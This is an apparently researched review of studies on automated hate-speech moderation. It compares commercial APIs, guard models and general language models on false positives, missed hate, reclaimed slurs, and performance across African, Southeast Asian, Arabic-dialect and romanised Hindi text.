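| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

One of OpenAI's ToxiGen figures looks wrong, because the paper reports an accuracy of 70%, but its two rates imply about 81% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. A miss rate of about 54% would be consistent with the reported accuracy.

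All five services flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where strong language is common. Most also missed large shares of the subtler hate speech in ToxiGen and SBIC. A service's measured accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the test data. Perspective's AUC was 0.70 on HateXplain but 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective.

The services miss some hateful texts because the threshold for flagging is too high. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts although its AUC was a respectable 0.83. It ranked many of those texts above the harmless ones but gave them scores too low to trigger a flag. A customer could lower the threshold, but of the five companies only Jigsaw gave real guidance on choosing one. Google told customers in its documentation not to depend on the scores for accuracy.

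### Text about Muslim and Jewish people

The most extreme result concerns religion. ToxiGen contained 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385. At least 185 of the flagged texts must therefore have been harmless, which is a false-positive rate of at least 92.5%. The service missed at most 15 of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's false-positive rate reached 99% on ToxiGen, where its worst results were for texts about Jewish and disabled people.

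For most other groups they report pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues devised. Ordinary AUC for a group is calculated only from texts about that group, so it can be high even if all of those texts score too high. In Dixon and colleagues' example, which uses invented comments about tall, average and short people, AUC is 0.93 within each group, although the comments about short people all have inflated scores. Pinned AUC mixes the group's comments with an equal number from the whole dataset, so that harmless comments about short people are compared with toxic comments about everyone. Pinned AUC is 0.79 for short people and 0.84 for the other two groups.

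In this table, the first number in each cell is for Civil Comments and the second is for ToxiGen.

| Pinned AUC | Muslim people | Jewish people | LGBTQIA+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Google | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.76 |
| Microsoft | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
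| Perspective | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.90 |

Four of the five services handled texts about women better than texts about Muslim, Jewish or LGBTQIA+ people in both datasets, while OpenAI's did so in only one. Pinned AUC does not separate wrong flags from misses, but Hartmann and colleagues say the services tended to over-flag text about Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. The services more often missed hatred of disabled, Asian and Latino people.

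Google's service does no better than chance on ToxiGen's sentences about Muslim and Jewish people, possibly because some of its categories describe a text's subject rather than its tone. The service returns a separate score for each category, including subjects such as "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons". Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they judged to fit each dataset. If those included "Religion & belief" and "Health", a harmless sentence about a synagogue or a wheelchair would be flagged as hate speech because of its topic.

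This would explain a result that the researchers found hard to reconcile with the rest. Google's scores changed little when they replaced "Muslim" with "Christian" in otherwise identical sentences, as expected if both words triggered the same religion category. It would also explain why "tax" and "weapon" were among the words that contributed most to Google's wrong flags. A customer who removed every post with a high score in any category would still block a lot of harmless religious talk, but the 99% figure is poor evidence that Google's model classifies such talk as hateful.

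### Swapping words and dividing up the score

Hartmann and colleagues replaced "Muslim" with "Christian" as part of a larger test, in which they matched 34 terms for minority groups with terms for a dominant group. They made the swaps in 25,738 of Dixon's template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. The bias towards a term was the difference between a sentence's scores before and after the swap, regardless of the sentence's correct label.

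The five services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average score of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for "Being Jewish is fun" and 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". These differences are small, and none of the averages would trigger a flag at a threshold of 0.5. A word's effect matters most when the rest of a post is already near the threshold. Replacing "straight" with "gay" had a much larger effect, raising the average score by 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, but only in harmless sentences. OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white", which fits the finding that services miss more hatred of Latinos.

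The swaps in real sentences are weaker evidence on religion than their number suggests, because HateXplain's annotators had labelled 97% of the 4,140 sentences with a Muslim term as hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues next examined the errors word by word, with a technique called SHAP. It divides a text's score among its words by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For a text with n words, the contribution of word i is

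φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is any set of words other than word i, and f(S) is the score when all words outside S are masked. In effect, the method reveals the words in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when word i appears.

In an invented example, the service scores the text "gay wedding" 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.6 with only "gay" visible, 0.1 with only "wedding" visible, and 0.5 with both visible. Revealing "gay" adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if second, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. For "wedding", the changes are 0 and −0.1, which average −0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.4, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

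The calculation needs many queries per text, so the researchers ran it only on texts that the services had misclassified in ToxiGen and HateXplain, which still took more than a million queries. The words that contributed most to wrong flags on ToxiGen included "gay", "Muslim" and "Christians" for OpenAI, "Mormon" and "Hindu" for Google, and "queer" and "black" for Perspective. In the missed texts, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores. Because the analysis covers only errors, it shows which words drove the wrong flags but not how often the services flag harmless texts containing the word "Muslim".

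Two of the researchers then read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses, using the word contributions to judge the cause of each.

| Share of wrong flags | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Reply opposing hate | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
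| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Coder thought the text was hateful | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Coder was unsure | 10% | 13% | 17% | 9% | 11% |

The last two rows show that the real error rates throughout this audit may be considerably lower than the published ones. For OpenAI and Perspective, the coders could not confirm nearly a quarter of the "wrong" flags as mistakes. Among the misses, they judged 7% to 12% not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The low percentages for dialect and reclaimed slurs are also uninformative without knowing how many such texts the datasets contain.

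### Seven systems and the same hostile sentences

By 2025 platforms could also moderate with general language models. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared four of them (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) with Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. They assembled more than 1.3 million sentences from parts. Most were hostile and combined "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, an insult such as "are a drain on the system" and sometimes a call for violence. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so any difference in results between groups must come from the group's name.

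The seven systems scored hostile sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.82 for sentences about sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.77 for gender, 0.74 for religion, 0.72 for disability and 0.58 for social class. Evidence on class is rare in this field, but this figure concerns the people attacked, not the people writing. It doesn't show that poor people get less protection, because the class groups included "rich people" and "the elite" as well as "poor people" and "beggars". The low score may also reflect the fact that many hate-speech policies don't cover class.

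Scores varied widely between systems. Mistral's moderation service gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.97, compared with 0.81 from OpenAI's, 0.64 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.59 from both GPT-4o and Perspective. The same sentences with "woke people" as the target averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's.

Some of these gaps are differences in scores rather than in decisions to flag a comment. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, while GPT-4o rated severity from 1 to 10. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so a comment scored 0.5 would be flagged by OpenAI's service but not by Mistral's. Comparisons between groups within a single system are more reliable. OpenAI's average score for insults aimed at Christians was well above its threshold, while its average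 for the same insults aimed at "woke people" was very close to it, so many of the insults aimed at "woke people" must have passed.

The general language models returned both a rating and a yes-or-no verdict, and the rating at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes" differed between groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence with the worst slurs, regardless of the rating they had given it.

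Fasching and Lelkes also tested praise, such as "All [group] are great people". When the group's name was not a slur, most systems gave these sentences average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high score as a possible false positive, but a platform that bans support for hate groups would want such praise flagged. The systems also disagreed about praise that contained racial slurs against Black people, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.86 and 1.00 and OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14.

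Nobody labelled the sentences individually, so the study measures disagreement rather than error. One of its hostile sentences is "Some Republicans are too sensitive", which few platforms would remove. The disagreement still matters to users, because the same post can stay up on one site and disappear from another that uses a different company's model. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) argue in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that the censorship built into deployed models explains the differences between models better than safety training alone.

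### The same slur from an insider and an outsider

Neither audit varied the author's identity, which matters most for a reclaimed slur. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) did in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, using a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. They made templates from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, for example "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and filled each template with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results twice, once imagining an author from the group named by the slur and once imagining an outsider.

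The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. For about two-thirds of the posts, the right answer therefore depends on whether the author is an insider. However well a system interprets language, if it receives only the text, it must give both authors the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, the open-source classifier Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B. Detoxify was bound to do badly, because the researchers had picked tweets that it rated highly toxic. They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate the false-positive rate. If a share h of the posts is harmful,

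false-positive rate = recall × h ÷ (1 − h) × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

The results below are approximate, because the published figures are rounded.

| Harmless insider posts flagged | Plain prompt, all posts | Plain prompt, posts clearly by an insider | Author stated, with four worked examples, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 59% | 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 45% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 28% | 11% |

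Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models did worst on the 464 posts that make the author's group membership clear, for instance with the word "us", because no model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on them. But the published recall figures imply that only about 15 of these posts were harmful, and with so few, even a small rate of wrong flags sharply lowers precision and F1. By false-positive rate, all three models did better on these posts than on the whole set, though a rate of 59% is still very high. The clues to membership may have helped the models, or the posts may have been milder.

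The models' scores depended too much on which slur a post contained. With the plain prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy in which Dorn and colleagues told the models whether the author was an insider and gave them four examples with step-by-step explanations. LLaMA 2's false-positive rate fell by more than two-thirds, but the share of harmful insider posts it missed rose from 10% to 22%. Mistral 7B's miss rate rose much more, to 72%. Telling LLaMA 2 who the author was without giving examples had made almost no difference, so most of the improvement came from adding the examples. A platform could write such examples, but it seldom knows whether an author belongs to the group.

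### Written definitions as a remedy

For models that read a written policy, a simpler fix is to explain reclaimed language in the policy. Chance and Chang tested this on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, which community members had labeled for *IYKYK*. A majority of annotators had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, assuming the author belonged to the group the word targets. The systems were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Omni-Moderation, four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective.

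Across all three slurs, agreement with the community's labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system had a negative kappa and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, perhaps because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. Llama Guard 3 put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same hazard category, almost always "Hate". Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts raised harassment and hate scores, but it gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores near zero.

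Specialised moderation models did not consistently do better or worse than general ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model Google built it from, but WildGuard did worse than its general counterpart.

Chance and Chang may be right that the n-word results show a burden falling mainly on Black users, but the labels are too noisy to establish this. When the annotators classified the kind of reclamation in a post, they too agreed least on the n-word and most on the b-word. If community members hardly agree with one another, no model can agree closely with their majority vote. Chance and Chang treated both kinds of reclamation as one label, which may have reduced the noise somewhat. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, which is harder to excuse because it would be wrong under almost any set of labels.

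For the prompt test, the researchers gave the models two versions of the task. In the plain version, they asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the fuller version, they defined both terms, explained eight contexts in which people use slurs, and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a line to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation.

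The fuller prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not take part, because their verdicts do not depend on a prompt of this kind. ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64, which sounds impressive until one works out the score for a system that labels every post "reclaimed":

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 ÷ (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

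A model can therefore raise its F1 score substantially just by labeling more posts as reclaimed. This is roughly what happened with ShieldGemma. The added line lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The model had become more lenient in general, so it was also more likely to allow real abuse.

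The definitions had a more obvious effect on the models' justifications. With the plain prompt, the justifications cited details such as emojis, playful affection or an imbalance of power. With the fuller prompt, they repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", whatever the slur. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the fuller prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. A moderator who read these explanations might think the model had applied the policy carefully, when it had mostly repeated the policy's wording. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions.

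The test has a flaw that affects both conclusions. The annotators assumed that the author was from the community, but only the fuller prompt included this assumption. With the plain prompt, the models therefore had a different task from the annotators, which could account for some of the low agreement. The fuller prompt added both definitions and the statement about the author, so any improvement may come from the statement and not from the definitions.

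Other evidence on definitions is mixed. Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, varying the prompt length, the rating scale and the definition of hate speech. Each general model gave nearly the same verdicts across the prompts, with an alpha above 0.9. But in the Bluesky study by Majumdar's team, detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. The results probably differ because the texts did. A call to exterminate a group is hate speech under any reasonable definition, while ordinary social media posts include many borderline cases that an exception can settle. Reclaimed slurs are also borderline, but a definition cannot settle them because the missing information is about the author.

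Chance and Chang suggest that platforms send such posts to human reviewers and involve the affected communities in writing policy. Reviewers can look at a profile or the rest of a conversation, but they may not if they have only seconds for each post.

The models in all these tests, including Chance and Chang's 2026 study, date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind the current frontier. Newer models may handle context much better. Gemini 3.5, for example, was the best general model on the Bluesky posts, although that test did not single out reclaimed language. Better handling of context would help with neutral mentions of a group and with replies that oppose hate, where the text alone is enough to judge the post. It would help less with the two-thirds of QueerReclaimLex posts where the verdict depends on who wrote them, unless the platform also gave the model the surrounding conversation.

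### From test sentences to real traffic

A few hundred constructed sentences can establish that a service makes a certain kind of mistake. They can't establish how often users run into it, which depends on

share of posts wrongly flagged = share of posts of that kind × error rate on them

Suppose a system wrongly flags 80% of harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, and such posts make up one in 10,000 on the platform. The mistake affects 0.008% of all posts, far too few to show up in overall accuracy. But it affects 4% of the posts of a user who writes one such post in twenty. The test sentences provide only the error rate, not how common such posts are. Data on frequency is rare, but 0.5% of the Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon and colleagues studied contained the identity term "gay".

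Test sets also contain far more abuse than real traffic, so a larger share of a service's flags are correct in tests than in real use. Amazon's service performed best on Civil Comments, with a false-positive rate of 7.5% and a miss rate of 8.1%. When half of all comments are harmful, about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 3% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

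Constructed sentences are probably too easy a test of whether a service misses abuse. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates do not capture coded language, cultural references or new slang. People who want to evade a filter have good reason to use all three. In *Lost in Moderation*, the coders attributed between 8% and 15% of each service's misses to unfamiliar or indirect names for a group, which a template with a fixed list of groups does not contain.

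## Benchmarks written by native speakers across languages, religions and regions

Most of the studies so far tested moderation models in English. The cheapest way to test one in Hausa or Tagalog is to translate the English test sentences, but a model can do well on these translations and still fail on what Hausa speakers post. They have their own slurs, switch languages mid-sentence, and may write in a script that hardly appears in the model's training data.

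### What translation leaves out

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) includes a tweet in isiZulu that warns dark-skinned people who like "amakwerekwere" films to keep away from eThekwini, the municipality around Durban. The word is a South African slur for migrants from elsewhere in Africa. The English version printed beside the tweet has "foreigner movies", which contains no slur. A test writer translating that English sentence into isiZulu would have no reason to choose the slur.

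A word's meaning can also vary within a country. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A keyword filter will therefore either flag northern greetings or miss southern abuse, depending on whether it lists the word.

Countries also differ in which groups need protection. Local experts consulted each country's legislation to choose the groups for *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), a set of functional tests for Southeast Asia. The Thai list includes vulnerable workers, and the Philippine and Vietnamese lists include people living with HIV.

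Ng and colleagues had language models draft translations of 655 English sentence templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Two native speakers of each language then edited or replaced the drafts, and local experts supplied group names and common slurs to insert. Finally, 12 native speakers checked 16,415 of the resulting sentences, with three people reading each one. A sentence passed only if all three gave it the intended label and none of them found it unnatural or dependent on missing context.

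About 17% of the sentences failed, including about 820 that made no sense. That is a high rate for translations that native speakers had already edited. Unchecked machine translations would probably contain more bad sentences, and a test based on them would count some of those sentences as errors by the moderator.

The models that Ng and colleagues tested had the most trouble with slang. They also struggled with implicit hate, which contains no slur or open insult, and with replies that oppose hate. The paper's abstract lists Tagalog as the language the models handled worst, but its introduction lists Vietnamese. The introduction suggests that Vietnamese was difficult partly because it is tonal, but Thai is tonal too.

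Three people gave each sentence in the final test the same label, so a model's mistakes are hard to excuse as differences of opinion. However, the templates reflect kinds of hate speech that researchers first catalogued in English. To get more local language, Ng and colleagues told a Southeast Asian language model to write another 19,802 sentences using slang. Native speakers checked only 400 of these, which makes the most colloquial part of the test the least reliable.

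### Real posts in fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* consists of real tweets in 15 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yorùbá, isiZulu, Nigerian Pidgin, and Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and recorded whether the hateful ones attacked people for their ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or something else.

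Such datasets are rare because tweets in these languages are hard to collect and annotate. Twitter's search tool supported only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the researchers had to search by keyword, location and account. They asked native speakers for hateful or controversial words, and social media influencers invited their followers to suggest more through an anonymous form. Existing language detectors performed poorly on posts that mixed languages and on languages written in more than one script, so the researchers trained their own. The usual online marketplaces had no annotators for these languages, so the researchers recruited and trained native speakers.

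Agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. These kappas are not comparable with the alphas reported for English data, many of which are lower. This version of kappa is calculated as if someone labelling at random would choose each of the three labels equally often, which makes agreement look higher when one label is much more common than the others.

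Muhammad and colleagues found that model performance depended heavily on the language, and that multilingual models helped where labelled data was scarce. Ranking the languages requires care because the amount of data varies widely. The dataset has 3,974 hateful tweets in Swahili but only 147 in isiZulu. If a researcher set aside a fifth of the isiZulu tweets for testing, about 29 would be hateful. A measured miss rate of 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

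*AfriHate* can't show how common hate is, or what share of a moderator's flags would be correct on an ordinary feed, because the team searched specifically for abuse. For eight of the languages, annotators also picked out likely examples before the main labelling began. Even so, most Hausa tweets in a pilot round were neutral, because many of the search keywords also had innocent meanings.

### Five open systems compared with native speakers

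*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) provides the most detailed scores across languages. Sabadin and colleagues took English sentences from *HateCheck* and sentences in ten other languages from *Multilingual HateCheck*. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated these sentences, so no language depended on machine translation alone.

The researchers used about 140 sentences of implicit hate in each language. They mixed these with 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as friendly swearing, neutral mentions of a group, and replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. They tested five systems on the mixture:

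- HurtLex, a list of offensive words that its makers built largely by translating an Italian list
- an open toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages
- a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard
- PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages, including all 11 in the test

Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises the company. The paper argues that moderators should recognise what a message does rather than which words it contains. Tuteliq takes the same approach, so the researchers have an interest in showing that existing systems rely on words. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they published their code and the systems' individual outputs.

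They compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a person identifies and the share of harmless sentences they correctly label as harmless. For yes-or-no judgements it equals AUC, so the two numbers are on the same scale. The last two columns give the share of implicit hate that the two larger guard models missed.

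| | Native speakers | Qwen3Guard, small (AUC) | Qwen3Guard, larger (AUC) | PolyGuard (AUC) | Missed by larger Qwen3Guard | Missed by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 9.3% | 4.3% |
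| French | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| German | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77.1% | 40.0% |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the human score was unusually low because annotators labelled 55% of the sentences that the test counts as harmless as hateful.

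Larger models helped in nine of the 11 languages, where AUC averaged 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. The small model did worst in Arabic and Hindi, which also gained least from larger models. AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than chance. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on the same sentences.

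The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with 50% for the small one. It also flagged fewer of the harmless Arabic sentences (29% compared with 43%), so it was mainly more lenient, and the extra misses don't show that it understood Arabic less well. The miss rates also depend on the researchers' decision to count Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as a pass. If they had counted it as a flag, the small model would have flagged 68% of the harmless sentences in Hindi and at least 78% in every other language.

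PolyGuard, which was designed to remedy poor language coverage, missed very little implicit hate in nine languages, but it flagged between 57% and 69% of the harmless sentences in every language. In English, its balanced accuracy at the threshold used in the test was only about 0.69, compared with about 0.83 for the larger Qwen3Guard. A higher threshold would help PolyGuard in English, because it usually scores hateful sentences above harmless ones (AUC 0.87).

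PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more implicit hate there than in any other language but Hindi. Arabic speakers would suffer from both over-flagging and under-protection. Moving the threshold would not help much, because reducing either problem would make the other worse.

### Hindi in another script

*Multilingual HateCheck* uses Latin letters for its Hindi sentences, as people often do online. HurtLex lists its Hindi words in Devanagari, the standard script, so it matched none of the sentences, which gave it a false-positive rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. The guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. An evaluation that reported only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers look like the best-served group.

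Training a model on a language is evidently not enough if people write it differently from the training data. According to Sabadin and colleagues, multilingual guard models rely substantially on safety data that developers machine-translated from English. Translation software normally writes Hindi in Devanagari, so PolyGuard's training data may have contained little romanised Hindi. The study did not test this explanation, which would require running the model on the same sentences in both scripts.

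The older toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the romanised implicit hate, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless sentences. Its AUC of 0.64 was the best of the five systems on Hindi but still poor. Sabadin and colleagues take the low miss rate as a sign that the classifier can handle romanised Hindi, but the many false positives weaken that interpretation.

All these scores come from a deliberately hard test, in which swear words and quoted insults are common in the harmless sentences and absent from the hateful ones. A system that relies on vocabulary will therefore tend to rate the harmless sentences as more hateful. In English, the word list's balanced accuracy was 0.43, which is below chance. A guard model with an AUC of 0.54 may still recognise open abuse in Hindi quite well.

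Developers designed the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to decide whether a social media post is hate speech. This mismatch could explain some of the over-flagging, but it would not by itself explain why the same models do so much worse in Arabic and Hindi than in Dutch.

Each language had only about 20 templates of implicit hate, so a difference of a few points between, say, Italian and German means little. The gaps for Arabic and Hindi are too large to dismiss this way. The test probably understates the global disparity, since none of its 11 languages has as little data as Somali or Twi.

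Mixed-language posts are also difficult to moderate, and this test did not cover them. People in multilingual societies may combine Hindi grammar with English nouns in one sentence, or change language between sentences. A word list for either language will match only part of such a post. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that error rates on mixed-language text are largely unknown because few evaluations include it.

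### Three dialects of Arabic

The Arabic row in the table also doesn't show differences between dialects. Speakers from Riyadh, Cairo and Casablanca use different everyday vocabularies, and the same word can have entirely different meanings in different dialects, as Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019) point out in *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* Social media users mostly write in dialect rather than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety.

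Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested sexism detection in three of these dialects. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three people from the relevant country labelled each one. Annotators had to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. The researchers adopted this rule after a pilot in which some annotators who met only a residence requirement gave very different answers from the rest.

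They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent general-purpose model from OpenAI, and four language models built for Arabic: ALLaM, Fanar, Jais-2 and Atlas-Chat. They gave each model the annotators' definition of sexism and eight worked examples. They also trained two smaller models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on about 1,500 labelled comments per dialect. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments.

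| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| AraBERT | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.776 |
| MARBERT | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| ALLaM | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.712 |
| Atlas-Chat | 0.676 | 0.577 | 0.742 |
| Jais-2 | 0.677 | 0.558 | 0.622 |
| Fanar | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

Every model except MARBERT did worst on Egyptian comments, and the gap was largest for the Arabic-centred models. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked two possible explanations. Fewer of the Egyptian comments were sexist, and annotators disagreed on fewer of them, but these differences accounted for at most 0.027 of the gap. The Egyptian comments were also further from Modern Standard Arabic, but within each dialect, most models' error rates did not clearly rise with that distance.

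The models may be worse at processing Egyptian Arabic. But the three Egyptian annotators may also have used a different standard for sexism than the Saudis and Moroccans, since they labeled the fewest comments sexist and agreed with one another most often. Separating these explanations would require new Egyptian annotators to label the same comments, which the researchers plan to arrange.

All four models built for Arabic did worse than the general OpenAI model and the small models trained on labels from the local community. They also generally did better with English instructions than with Arabic ones. The community's labels seem to have helped more than specialising in Arabic, although the comparison is uneven because the small models learned from far more examples.

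### Religious advice and sexism

GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar overall scores but made opposite mistakes. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors (71% to 86%, depending on the dialect) were false positives, meaning comments it wrongly flagged as sexist. AraBERT and MARBERT more often missed sexism, especially when it took the form of a rule about women's duties or a generalisation inside a longer story. They missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

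Religious speech accounted for many of the wrong flags. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged under two different prompts but both small models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or moral advice about modesty. One Egyptian commenter, for instance, told another woman that Muslim women have a duty to wear the hijab. Another 22 comments neutrally discussed gender roles, money or law.

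These labels are open to challenge. Each panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on what counts as sexist. However, all three annotators judged 23 of the 35 pieces of advice not to be sexist. The annotators also labelled as sexist some comments that policed women's dress, so they did not excuse everything said in the name of modesty.

If a platform decided that telling women how to dress always breaks its rules, GPT-5.6 Terra's flags would be correct. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave the model the annotators' definition but not the borderline examples from the annotators' guidelines, and those examples might have reduced the disagreement. Only one person classified the errors. The study also doesn't give a false-positive rate for religious speech, because nobody counted the advice on modesty that GPT-5.6 Terra didn't flag.

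The researchers chose videos about gender and deliberately sampled comments that a model had marked as sexist, which raised the share of sexist comments to 42%, higher than it would be in real comment sections. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist and about 20% of those that none did. If one comment in ten were clearly sexist and the rest clearly were not, only about a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's flags would be correct.

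### Hatred of religious minorities

A model trained on data about hate speech against religious groups can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, just as models trained on English data did with "gay". Albadi and colleagues collected 6,000 Arabic tweets from November 2017 by searching for neutral names of religious groups. Crowd workers judged 60% of the tweets mentioning Jews to be hateful, compared with 56% for atheists, 50% for Shia Muslims, 36% for Christians, 12% for Sunnis and 2% for Muslims in general.

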